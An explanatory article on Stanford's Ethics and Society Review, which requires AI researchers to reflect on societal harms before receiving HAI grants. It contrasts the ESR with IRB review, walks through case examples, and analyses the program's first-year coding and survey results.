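# Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: ethics reflection as a condition of AI research funding

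## What human-subjects review leaves out, and how the Stanford process works

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a procedure at Stanford University that researchers must complete before they can draw on certain grants. Applicants write a short ESR statement naming the harms their project might bring to society and explaining how the research design will reduce them. Faculty members from several disciplines read the statement, reply, and sometimes ask for another round of answers before they recommend that the funder release the money. The process began in 2020 at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* presented it as the first program at Stanford to require AI researchers to assess possible harm to society before they could receive funding.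 *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), describes the procedure and evaluates its first year.

American universities already had research ethics committees to protect the people who take part in studies. The ESR considers the patients, job applicants or citizens whom a technology may affect after the study is over.

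### Institutional review boards and the Common Rule

The existing committee is the institutional review board (IRB). Federal regulations require it to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It can also halt a study after unexpected serious harm to subjects.

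Human-subjects review grew out of medical scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis or giving them penicillin once it had become the standard treatment. The study ended after the press exposed it. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission on research ethics. The federal health department was already writing its own rules, whose wording the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* follows back to May 30 of that year. The commission's best-known work, the Belmont Report, came at the end of the decade. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) summarizes its three principles as respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The requirement of informed consent is an application of the first.

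On June 18, 1991, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that 15 other agencies adopted at the same time, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2022). It is usually called the Common Rule because the agencies share it. The rule was amended in 2005 and revised in 2017, with a general compliance date of January 2019 for the revision, according to HHS's *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble*.

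AI research gets past this system in two ways, and they are independent of each other.

Much AI research never reaches an institutional review board. The current federal regulation, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR), defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with that person, or obtains, uses or generates private information or samples that can readily be tied to that person. A team that trains a classifier on medical scans from which someone else has already removed all identifying details therefore has no human subjects. The classifier may one day help decide which patients a hospital treats first, even though none of those patients was a subject of the research that produced it. The regulation also exempts secondary research on identifiable data that are publicly available.

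Other AI projects do involve human subjects. If a laboratory tests a hiring tool on volunteers, the IRB will look at how the researchers obtain consent and what happens to the volunteers' data. It will not ask how the tool might affect job seekers in general, because under section 46.111 of the regulation, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its purview. The regulation's example of such an effect is "the possible effects of the research on public policy".

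The sentence uses "should", while the board's firm duties in the same section use "shall". Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a later version of the instructions to applicants, goes slightly further and claims that IRBs "are prohibited" from considering risks to society. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the program's web page, says more mildly that people generally read the sentence as a direction to decline such questions. The difference may not matter much in practice. The regulation's uneven treatment of knowledge is more striking. Under the same paragraph, a board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and "the importance of the knowledge" that the study may yield. The board can therefore count the expected value of knowledge in a project's favor without counting the harm that might come from applying it.

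The limit goes back to the 1970s commission, which used nearly the same words and the same example. *The Most Dangerous Branch*, a law article on research regulation, argues that the commission was thinking of the use of valid research. It says the commission never considered the damage that bad research might do, or whether some fields need closer scrutiny because policymakers may act on their findings. On that reading, the clause doesn't settle how review should handle either issue.

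There is still a good case for some limit. Stanford concedes on its own page that worry about IRB overreach is reasonable, since almost every action carries some risk of harm. A board free to weigh effects on public policy could refuse a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the laws that the findings might support. Some critics think boards already reach too far. In IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill*, Zachary Schrag, a historian and longtime IRB critic, argued that HHS lacks the statutory authority to regulate social science. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, called for a new balance between boards and investigators. These complaints are about human-subjects review, so they don't apply directly to a separate process like Stanford's, but they suggest how much resistance a plan to give IRBs a larger mandate would meet.

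*International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), a policy article in Science, reported that many other countries consider long-term implications for society in ethics review. In Spain, for instance, a royal decree requires reviewers of clinical trials to evaluate psychosocial issues. But *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, a literature review, describes research ethics boards as concerned with direct effects on subjects and less so with downstream applications.

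Some American writers want IRBs to move in the same direction. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* recommends that boards also consider the societal impact of portable brain scanners. A commentator in *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, on the blog of PRIM&R, a professional association for research oversight, suggested that AI's potential for downstream harm might be reason to revisit the whole framework. But a wider mandate would close only half of the gap. Even if Congress or HHS removed the sentence on long-range effects, the team with the anonymous scans would still have no human subjects and so no reason to go to a board.

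### Why the review is tied to grants

The Stanford process began with an email about a rejected grant proposal, in which Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked that IRBs focused on risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same proposal, told the story in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview with four of the founders. He recalled that Satz's comment expressed an uncertainty he had felt throughout his career, and he developed it into the idea of a societal review connected to funding. He took the idea to Margaret Levi, a political scientist who had been pursuing similar aims in the social sciences. They pitched it to HAI's leadership, who put them in touch with David Magnus, a bioethicist with long experience of ethics review. Betsy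 Rajala and Quinn Waeiss, at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, had central roles in running and evaluating the process, and wrote the PNAS article with the four faculty members.

The ESR's designers had a model in industry. Corporate laboratories do not fall under the same federal requirements as universities, as Tsai (2015) noted in *Disrupting IRB*, a talk on how Microsoft Research had built an ethics framework and submission system for its web researchers. According to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*, the program began in 2013 and registered an IRB with HHS in 2017. On its page, Stanford credits the program with extending the definition of "human subjects" to include risks to society, and PRIM&R's commentator says that Stanford modeled the ESR on it. Microsoft describes the program more narrowly, in terms of the rights and welfare of human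 participants in academic research, although it also offers researchers a list of questions about the potential impacts of using a given dataset. Stanford could take from Microsoft the idea that a review body may properly count harm to society among the risks of research, but it still needed a way to reach researchers who have no participants.

Voluntary tools, such as checklists and ethical guidelines, reach researchers who already care enough to use them, and those who have thought least about social consequences are the most likely to ignore them. Conferences can reach more researchers because they can require a statement with every submission. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. But by the time researchers submit a paper, they have already chosen the data, trained the model and run the experiments.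 They can describe a harm or warn others about it, but they can no longer easily redesign the project to avoid it.

A grant application comes before all this. Bernstein argued in the interview that AI projects which never need to engage with an IRB still need to apply for money. Funding therefore lets reviewers reach researchers whom human-subjects rules miss, while their plans are still easy to change. The ESR team made the same case in a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by Stanford HAI (2024), arguing that a condition on funding addresses the self-selection problem because every applicant has to take part. Making funding conditional on review was not new, since federal agencies already withhold support from non-exempt human-subjects research until an IRB has approved it.

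Tying the review to funding also limits its coverage. The ESR applies only where a funder agrees to hold back its money, so a Stanford researcher who pays for a risky project from another source does not go through it.

### From statement to recommendation

The process starts with the application. In its first instructions, *HAI Seed Grants 2020* (2020), Stanford HAI asked for a two-part supplement of about one page. The reviewing body was then still the Ethics Review Board.

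In the first part, applicants described the most important ethical challenges and risks at three levels: the society the research targets, groups within that society, and the rest of the world. The second level matters because risks do not fall equally on everyone, and marginalized people may be especially exposed. The third includes societies that the researchers did not have in mind but that their work might affect.

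In the second part, applicants had to state general principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce the risks, then turn them into specific design decisions in their own project. HAI gave the example of a healthcare algorithm that might be biased against Black patients. The applicants might propose the principle that developers audit all such algorithms for risks to underrepresented groups, then describe how they would collect the data to audit this one. HAI also asked how a team without the necessary expertise or perspectives would obtain them.

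Without this second part, an applicant could name a risk only to play it down, for example by writing that a system could in theory enable surveillance but that this is unlikely. That is harder to do when the applicant must next say what everyone in the field should do about surveillance, and then what this project will do. Stating a general principle also makes applicants think about the people who will build on their work, over whom they have no control.

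Applicants are to leave out anything that an IRB would handle. Stanford's later instructions assign privacy and fair pay for study participants to the IRB. The ESR covers privacy for people who encounter the technology after it leaves the laboratory, as well as effects on wages and jobs. In the interview, Magnus described researchers developing wearable robotic devices who had addressed the risks to their participants very well but had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices in the real world. Those problems did not exist in the laboratory, but the design could take them into account.

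HAI then conducts its ordinary review of scientific merit and forwards only the proposals it would like to fund to the ESR panel. This way, the panel does not spend time on projects that will get no money, and a proposal's ESR statement does not affect its scientific ranking. Researchers who reach the panel have nearly won their grants, which gives them a strong reason to answer its questions, and perhaps also a reason to agree to whatever will end the exchange soonest.

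The first panel's members came from fields including anthropology, history, computer science and medicine. Two panelists read each proposal together with its ESR statement. The panel considers the risks and planned mitigations in light of the project's possible benefits to society, and judges whether the statement is adequate. The researchers receive the panel's first written feedback without the panelists' names, which is useful at a single university because panelists may need to criticize a close colleague's project.

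In their feedback, panelists can point out a risk that the applicants missed, question a mitigation, or suggest a collaborator or an affected group to consult. The 2024 letter gives a hypothetical example in which researchers plan an AI tool to support doctors' decisions and recognize that doctors might rely on it too heavily. The researchers propose to follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" clinical judgment. A panelist might reply that the principle is not enough, ask how the tool's design puts it into effect, and point out that patients with complicated conditions would suffer most from an inattentive doctor.

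If the panel is satisfied, the review can end there. Otherwise the proposal goes into iteration, a further round in which the researchers must respond before the ESR will recommend funding. An ESR chair handles the exchange with them. The researchers' written replies are added to the original statement and may contain new commitments. According to Stanford's web page, the whole exchange takes one to two weeks.

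The ESR sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI makes the decision. Under the 2020 instructions, if the researchers and the panel could not agree on an approach, the case went to the institute's executive leadership. HAI wrote there that the board's goal was "not to act as a filter", and the later instructions describe the ESR as "a coach, not a reviewer". In an interview, Levi called it more a collaborative model than a compliance one, and Bernstein called it a gate to funding. Both descriptions fit. The panel cannot refuse a grant, but applicants cannot receive one until its questions are resolved, which gives the panel leverage that a voluntary consultation would lack.

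The two kinds of review compare as follows.

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Risks to human subjects | Risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world |
| Trigger | Research on human subjects that the Common Rule covers | An application to a participating grant program |
| Submission | Research protocol, with consent forms | ESR statement of about one page, with the grant proposal |
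| Timing | Before work with human subjects begins | After merit review, before the funder releases the money |
| Outcomes | Approval, required changes or disapproval | Recommendation to fund, at once or after iteration; the funder decides |
| Renewal | At least yearly for studies before the full board, with exceptions | No renewal step in the instructions to applicants |

An IRB has more authority than the ESR panel. Under the Common Rule, university officials may not approve a study that the IRB has not approved, though they may reject one that it has. HAI's leaders, however, may fund a project despite the panel's doubts.

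An IRB also oversees a study for longer than the ESR does. Investigators must report proposed changes promptly and, except in an emergency, wait for approval before making them. The ESR reviews a project at the start, when researchers know least about what they will find. Levi acknowledged this difficulty in 2021, when she said the team was considering ways to help researchers who discover new ethical implications during a project.

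## What applicants and reviewers wrote about the risks of proposed projects

In the ESR's first year, HAI forwarded 41 proposals that it wanted to fund, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel cleared 25 of the seed projects with written feedback that the researchers did not have to answer. It asked the other ten seed projects and all six large ones to iterate. Three of those ten seed projects went through more than one further round. The ESR eventually recommended all 41 proposals.

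*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), which preceded the PNAS article, gives these counts and explains how the panel sorted the proposals. Panelists scored projects from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), and the researchers never saw the scores. The chairs brought the highest-scoring projects to a meeting, where they and the panelists decided which teams had to reply. Panelists disagreed about how hard to press researchers, and at least one was interested in vetoing several projects.

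A perfect approval record could mean that researchers fixed what worried the panel or that the panel settled for too little, so the exchanges between applicants and reviewers are better evidence. Bernstein and colleagues describe three, and Stanford HAI has published accounts of two more. The program and its funder chose all five examples, though not all are flattering.

### An AI tutor

In one of the large proposals, six faculty members in computer science, education and psychology wanted to build new AI tutors and test them online and in ordinary schools. In their ESR statement, they promised tools that would multiply what teachers could do and would teach fully autonomously only where no human teacher was available.

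The panel asked what in the design would make the tutoring system more useful as an aid to teachers than as a replacement for them. A school district short of money might buy the tutor to employ fewer teachers, whatever its inventors had intended. The panel also asked whether the training data would include students from varied backgrounds, and how the team would recruit them. Otherwise the tutor might work best for communities that were already well placed to benefit.

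The panel's last question was about the goal the system would learn to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and comes to favor those that earn the most reward, in this case for keeping students engaged over the long term. For example, the tutor might have to choose between two styles of lesson for a class in which half the students are well prepared and half are struggling. One style raises the share of well-prepared students who finish the course from 60 to 80 percent. The other raises the share of struggling students who finish from 10 to 20 percent. A system rewarded for every student who stays will choose the first style, even if nobody programs any prejudice into it and the struggling students need help more. The panel pointed out that the students most likely to drop out often come from poorer families, and asked how the team would guard against this bias.

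On jobs, the researchers cited work that ranks teaching among the occupations AI is least likely to displace, and they committed to designing their systems on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student. On data, they put a colleague who specializes in inclusive education in charge and promised to test whether the tutor still worked when moved to different groups of students. On the reward, they replied that their research already aimed to answer the panel's question, and they promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers and passed the proposal.

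Having a teacher in the room constrains the design because it rules out a tutor that runs a classroom alone. It is unclear how this fits with the online trials, or with the team's original exception for places without teachers. The promised tests would change the evaluation more than they would change the tutor, but an outsider could later check whether the team had run them. The promise about the reward is the weakest, because the team committed only to consulting people, which does not change the design. It could have committed to a different objective, such as one that gives extra weight to students at high risk of dropping out, though consultation may be reasonable at the start of a project whose research question is how to set the objective.

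### Surveillance and toxic chemicals

The harm from the other four projects would come from other people's use of the technology, which the project teams could not fully control.

A seed project in Earth science and computer science proposed models for remote sensing, the analysis of data collected by satellites and aircraft, to serve sustainability research. The applicants recognized that their models might work less well in some parts of the world. They promised to benchmark them globally, with a particular focus on Africa, because similar models concentrate on America. This commitment was a substantive part of the research design. The applicants included it in their statement before any panelist had read it, so the requirement to write a statement may have contributed to the commitment, but the panel's feedback did not.

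The applicants also recognized that authoritarian states might use such models for mass surveillance. They argued that the project added little risk because these states could already collect the data to train their own models, and they promised to confine their own work to sustainability. Panelists objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to stop it, and that the applicants were assuming malicious actors would prefer other datasets. They suggested gathering data on how others already survey the people in each area, but they did not require a reply, and the review led to no new commitment on surveillance.

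Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering proposed sensors to detect stress at work without invasive equipment. They acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the sensors to watch people, but offered only to take privacy and users' agency seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After meeting with an ESR chair, the team described how it would protect its data, but still did not address what would happen once a company sold the product. The team finally promised to explain the privacy-preserving aspects of the design, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, which the ESR judged appropriate to the level of risk.

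That promise changed what the researchers would write, but not the sensor itself. Papers can influence how other engineers build such devices, and a Stanford team may have more influence than most, but an employer who wants to monitor staff doesn't have to follow their advice. Stanford's later ESR instructions to applicants include a similar promise among their model mitigations, but pair it with a commitment to run the sensing algorithm on the user's own device and keep all the data there. That would make it harder for an employer to collect the data.

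Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, led a project on buildings that sense how their occupants feel and adapt to them. In a Stanford HAI article on the pilot, she said privacy had been on her team's agenda from the start. Reviewers still worried that employers might use the system to monitor workers or solely to raise productivity. The team had not thoroughly considered that a future employer in the building might misuse the sensors. After the exchange, it began considering new ways to aggregate and anonymize the data, and it expanded its research into how people do and do not want others to use their information. Billington also began arguing for privacy-preserving research in her talks.

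Here the review seems to have changed the research agenda as well as the wording, though "considering" new ways to anonymize data is not the same as adopting one. It is hard to say how much of the change the review caused. Others working on such buildings were also interested in privacy. HPI's *Designing for Privacy-Preserving Smart Spaces* describes a separate project, led by James Landay, on how designers can anticipate the privacy implications of smart buildings. Landay, an HAI associate director, is listed as Billington's co-author in Billington Lab's *Hybrid Physical Digital Spaces for Enhanced Sustainability and Wellbeing*.

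The last project aimed to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, but such a tool could also help someone search for poisons. According to Stanford HAI's letter to the National Science Foundation (2024), the researchers identified this risk with the help of examples in the ESR's instructions. They promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. Panelists pressed them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. Here the letter cites *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (Shankar and Zare, 2022).

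The ESR had no ready answer either. In Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), Magnus recalled researchers who wanted to reduce the potential for misuse but "had no idea of what to do". Their requests led him and colleagues to develop a general framework for biomedical AI, with measures such as restricted access to models. The framework may help later applicants. Neither account mentions a change to the toxicity predictor.

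Researchers made even the firmest of these commitments before they had done most of the work. The documents can show that someone named a risk and that a team promised a response. Checking whether the team kept its promise would require comparing the finished project with the ESR statement. It would be even harder to tell whether the promise prevented any harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for researchers to include a brief update in their annual grant reports, which could reveal broken promises, but their first-year evaluation has no such follow-up.

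### Counting the risks in 35 seed proposals

To see which risks came up across the program, one member of the ESR team read all the ESR statements and panel responses for the 35 seed proposals and sorted the issues into 14 themes. A second member independently coded a subset. The two agreed closely: Cohen's kappa averaged 0.96 across themes and ranged from 0.83 to 1.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

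κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two coders each find a theme in 30 percent of the documents, and their judgments match on 90 percent of all documents. By chance, both would say yes 9 percent of the time and no 49 percent, so they would agree on 58 percent. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

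The high figure means two people who knew the program could apply the labels in the same way. It does not measure whether a different pair of panelists would have raised the same issues about a project. Bernstein and colleagues thought different panelists would probably have a similar level of concern, but called for a study of the specific issues they would raise.

These are the numbers of proposals on which applicants and panelists raised eight of the 14 themes:

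| Theme | Example | Applicants | Panelists |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Representativeness | A study of student well-being leaves out low-income students | 18 | 6 |
| IRB matters | Consent and data security for participants | 14 | 6 |
| Diverse design and deployment | Designers of a school-choice system consult disadvantaged parents | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | An authoritarian government adopts a tool for surveillance | 10 | 8 |
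| Harms to society | Automation costs people their jobs | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to subgroups | Poorer people face technical barriers to using an AI system | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy | People lose control over their personal information | 4 | 1 |
| Tool or user error | A user misreads a model's output | 2 | 4 |

The applicant and panelist columns are not directly comparable, because coders counted every issue in the applicants' statements but counted panelists' issues only if the applicants had not already raised them. In these counts, applicants were most often concerned about who was missing from their data, and panelists about who would be harmed by the result. Eighteen teams had already covered representativeness, which left the panel less to add about it.

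Allowing for this removes most of the apparent difference. If panelists added a theme only where applicants had left it out, they raised representativeness on six of the remaining 17 projects (35 percent) and harms to subgroups on 11 of the remaining 28 (39 percent). This assumption may not always hold, since a panelist could add a new issue within a theme the applicants had already covered. But the figures are better evidence that panelists raised what applicants had left out than that they cared about different harms.

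Panelists raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 they cleared without requiring a reply. But they suggested specific mitigation strategies on only six projects, referred the researchers to particular earlier work on four, and identified a possible collaborator on two.

A much larger European comparison also found that reviewers notice issues applicants leave out. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, examined 4,936 proposals from the European Union's research program. Applicants identified about 8,000 ethics issues and outside experts more than 18,000. In the physical sciences and engineering, the experts found more than three times as many as the applicants. However, the sample included only proposals with conditional ethics clearance, so it left out those in which applicants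 had already dealt with everything. The European categories also include animals and participants' personal data, among other matters, and much of this lies outside the ESR's remit. In both programs, reviewers tend to find some problems because their job is to look for them, and the counts don't distinguish grave oversights from minor ones.

Many applicants were unsure which problems belonged in an ESR statement. Fourteen statements discussed matters for an IRB, such as how to stop an assistive robot from injuring people in laboratory tests. Panelists made the same mistake on six projects, often asking for details about consent or data privacy that applicants had rightly left out. The two reviews are easy to confuse because privacy can belong to either, depending on whose privacy is at stake. In response, the ESR team revised its instructions to stress the difference.

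Scientific method was a less common source of confusion, mentioned by one applicant and in two panel responses. The panel had trouble agreeing on whether it was an ethical matter. Bernstein and colleagues note that sociologists may say it is, because a badly designed study can mislead policymakers.

### Why the 2024 figures do not show a trend

By November 2024 the ESR had many more proposals to count. In its letter, Stanford HAI reported bias as a risk in 80 percent of HAI projects, motivated misuse in 61 percent, worsened inequity in 60 percent and erosion of privacy in 45 percent. Errors by the tool or model came up in 34 percent, the exclusion of affected communities in 26 percent and user error in 23 percent.

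The categories changed after the first year, so these figures don't reliably show whether concern about privacy rose or concern about including affected people fell. In the first year, applicants and panelists together raised privacy on at most five of the 35 seed projects, or 14 percent, about a third of the 2024 share. They raised diverse design on up to 21, or 60 percent, more than twice the 2024 share. But the first-year coders put participants' data privacy under IRB matters and some forms of surveillance under dual use. Their diverse-design theme covered any effort to bring in relevant perspectives, while the 2024 category covers the exclusion of affected communities. "Bias" in the 2024 list covers skewed data and skewed outputs, which the earlier scheme could have divided between representativeness and harms to subgroups.

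The later percentages also describe the program's whole run up to 2024, not that year's proposals, and they combine what applicants and panelists wrote.

The ESR also changed its instructions. After reviewing more than 70 proposals, it gave applicants a list of common risks to consider: representativeness, diverse design, dual use and harms to subgroups. Each came with an example and a model mitigation, and some of the mitigations resembled promises that teams had made in the first year. An applicant who reads the list may, as the chemists did, notice a danger that the whole team would otherwise have missed. Another may copy a suitable risk and its remedy into the statement without much thought, and both statements would add equally to the count.

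## What researchers said in the survey and interviews

A promise in an ESR statement may not show whether the team thought hard about a risk or just wanted the funding, so Bernstein and colleagues also asked the researchers about the process. They sent a survey to the lead researcher on each of the 35 seed projects and heard back from 23 projects, or 66 percent. They then invited the leads to interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. Sixteen researchers from 15 projects took part between December 14, 2020 and February 5, 2021. Five of those 15 projects had gone through iteration.

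The survey left out the six large grants, the only group in which every team had to answer the panel.

### What 26 answers can support

In their PNAS abstract, Bernstein and colleagues report that all respondents were willing to submit future projects to the ESR and that 58 percent felt it had influenced the design of their project. The percentages suggest that 26 people responded, so a few projects probably had more than one respondent. For example, 8 percent of respondents had discussed ethics within the past day, 27 percent within the week and 46 percent within the month, while 19 percent said it had been longer or could not recall. These percentages correspond to 2, 7, 12 and 5 people out of 26.

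The published confidence intervals are also consistent with 26 respondents. If the true share of willing researchers is *p*, the chance that all 26 say yes is *p*²⁶. That chance is 2.5 percent when *p* is about 0.87, the lower end of the interval in PNAS. With 23 respondents, the lower end would be 0.85.

| Answer | Share | Likely count | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Would submit to the ESR again | 100% | 26 of 26 | 87–100% |
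| ESR influenced the project's design | 58% | 15 of 26 | 37–77% |
| ESR made public criticism less likely | 73% | 19 of 26 | 52–88% |
| ESR influenced the design (iterated projects only) | 67% | 4 of 6 | 22–96% |
| Would return only if required (projects that did not iterate) | 37% | 7 of 19 | 16–62% |

The first two intervals are published, and the others were calculated from the likely counts using the same method. The two subgroups add up to 25, perhaps because someone skipped a question, so either six or seven respondents had iterated.

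With so few people, the gap between 67 and 58 percent is not meaningful. If one of the four had answered differently, the share among researchers who iterated would have dropped from 67 to 50 percent, below the 58 percent among those who did not. The Stanford Daily applied the 67 percent to all 16 projects that iterated, but six of those were the large grants, whose leaders never received the survey.

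About 11 of the 15 researchers who reported an influence had not iterated; they had only written a statement and read the panel's comments. The interviews suggest how that could be enough. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of their technology because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. A social scientist talked to a colleague on the project about implications of AI that a psychologist would not have known. For these researchers, part of the influence came from having to write something that other faculty would read.

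The 100 percent figure overstates support for the ESR, because it includes seven people who would return only if required. The ESR is already a condition of the grant, so those seven said little more than that they would accept the terms. Everyone who had iterated would return voluntarily, as would 12 of the 19 who had not, or about 73 percent overall. That is still a good reception for extra paperwork. Bernstein told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that he had expected researchers to complain about red tape.

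The answers about public criticism are harder to interpret, because a team can avoid criticism either by making its project safer or by describing it more carefully.

The intervals account for chance but not for the 12 projects that did not respond. The share reporting an influence on design was 58 percent. If each of the 12 had sent one answer, it could have been anywhere from 39 percent, if none reported an influence, to 71 percent, if all did.

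### How much the projects changed

Four of the 16 interviewees named a concrete change they had made because of the ESR. Two described significant changes, including one who changed the project's guiding research question. A third changed how the team engaged with local experts, and the fourth modified the project's approach to privacy and dual use.

Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the ESR to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design. The last interviewee thought the review could have had an effect, but even at the funding stage it came too late, because the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

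Four interviewees named a change and six expected to make one. Together they make up 63 percent of interviewees, close to the 58 percent of survey respondents who reported an influence. Many of those respondents may therefore have been thinking of a change they expected to make.

Other accounts of the survey have been less careful. Bernstein told the School of Humanities and Sciences that the process had benefited the design of half the projects, although respondents had reported only an influence, and 12 projects had reported nothing. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in natural language processing, says the ESR's designers tested their board and found that it influenced the resulting proposals. But the 58 percent figure reflects researchers' impressions, and nobody measured how much the proposals had changed.

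The ESR had so far influenced researchers' thinking more often than their actions. Eight interviewees said it raised issues that were new to them, and six more said it made them think further about issues they were already considering. Many were new to this kind of question. Ten said they engaged with research ethics frequently or increasingly, but when the interviewers asked what that involved, only three people mentioned anything beyond the scope of an IRB.

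### Vague questions and unranked concerns

Researchers most consistently asked for more scaffolding, which is what Bernstein and colleagues call prompts, examples and feedback that help researchers reason about ethics. Several interviewees found the instructions for the ESR statement too vague. One engineer said it was very difficult to "poke holes in your own story" and wanted specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic. Others suggested a workshop, a training module or a set of good past statements. Nobody asked for a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have time for a more burdensome process.

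The ESR team acted on much of this. Stanford University's later instructions include a list of common risks and model mitigations, a table separating the ESR's concerns from the IRB's, and a folder of example statements that only people at Stanford can open. How much applicants will use this help is uncertain. Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that many researchers who wanted more material had not spent time on the existing material. A social scientist who asked for more structure also worried that statements would start to follow a template.

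A second complaint, harder to fix with better instructions, was that the ESR gave researchers too little help weighing ethical concerns. A medical researcher said the hard part was deciding how important a concern was and whether a project's benefits outweighed it, and that the ESR had not helped with either. An engineer's team had considered most of the issues the panel asked about, but the engineer could not tell how serious the panel thought each one was.

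The panel's scores, which it did not share with researchers, were a rough measure of seriousness. Sharing them might have made the feedback feel like a grade, undermining the aim of coaching. But panelists could still separate the problems a team must address from those it might consider. A list of common risks helps applicants find a problem, but they can't tell from it how much the problem matters in their own project.

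Another engineer compared the comments to a paper review because the panel picked out missing details instead of offering perspectives the team lacked. Bernstein and colleagues had also noticed that the panelists, who are academics, naturally acted more as reviewers than as coaches.

One researcher who went through several exchanges with the panel said the last reply felt like "busy work" because the panel's questions were not going to change the research design. The researcher also could not see how the process differed from IRB review.

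An earth scientist had a much better exchange with panelists, who asked how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher replied that being close to an ice sheet does not make a community's sea level change more than anyone else's, and the panelists accepted this. The researcher said it felt like dealing with people who listened, and that having to invent an answer for a form would have felt like bureaucracy. The ESR team has considered replacing some written replies with short meetings, which might produce more exchanges of this kind but would take more of the panelists' time.

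### Whether the panel should be able to reject projects

The panel can only advise HAI, but survey respondents generally favored letting the ESR reject proposals, and none disagreed moderately or strongly. However, the statement they rated was about "an especially ethically problematic proposal", which few people would defend funding. It is harder to settle who decides that a proposal is that bad, and the wording takes this for granted. The ESR had also ended up supporting every respondent's proposal, so none of them had lost a grant because of its review.

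Opinion was more divided in the interviews. Eleven of the 16 interviewees supported a power to reject to some degree, but five of those eleven strongly urged the ESR to prioritize iteration by giving every team a chance to revise its statement. They wanted the ESR to reject only teams that would not engage with the panel's recommendations, and only after a set, documented point. The more hesitant interviewees were mainly engineers.

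A medical researcher objected that the ESR faces no consequences for its mistakes. The researcher assumed that an IRB would be in serious trouble if it passed too many harmful experiments, but that nothing similar would happen to the ESR if a project it had cleared turned out badly. This is a good reason to leave the decision with HAI, which funds the research and is publicly associated with it. It is also a reason not to treat the ESR's approval as a certificate that a project is safe.

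One engineer feared that applications would get a weighted score combining scientific merit with social good. HAI guards against this by finishing its merit review first. But four interviewees wanted the ESR to weigh a project's potential harms against its benefits before rejecting it, and an earth scientist said that investigators were often not qualified to make that judgment themselves. To weigh harms against benefits, a panel must judge how much good a project is likely to do, so if it can also refuse funding, social value will affect who gets funded even without a combined score.

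Another engineer worried that a board would stop researchers from studying important questions. The engineer argued that problematic technologies would appear anyway, and that ethical concern about an outcome could make it more important to investigate. This argument works well for a project that studies how employers misuse sensors, but less well for one that develops a better sensor that employers could misuse. A third engineer would let the panel stop a project only if it could immediately show that people were being harmed. This standard would exclude almost everything the ESR exists to consider, because the harms in its remit mostly occur after the research is over.

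### The missing comparison

Even if every researcher had replied, it would be hard to say what the ESR had caused. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed researchers only after they had gone through the review, so there is no baseline for their earlier attitudes or habits. The study also had no comparison group of similar researchers who had received grants without an ESR. A few participants said they had applied to the program because of the ethics review, which suggests that some were already more interested in ethics than their colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their analysis exploratory. They add that the results could understate the effect if it had weakened by the time people answered.

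People may also exaggerate how much an ethics review has influenced them. *Machine learning for precision medicine*, a study of AI developers, warns that participants in ethics research may emphasize answers that make them look good to investigators. Its researchers gave developers group design exercises instead of relying on direct questions. The ESR's evaluation used direct questions, and interviewers told participants that a report would go to the executive committee of HAI, which was funding their work.

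The people who designed and ran the ESR also evaluated it, though they took some precautions. The interviewers were not ESR or HAI faculty, and they promised not to attach names to quotations. One co-author, a dean who supervised some of the researchers and panelists, did not analyze the data. These steps would have made it easier for participants to criticize the program, but they could not make up for the missing comparison.

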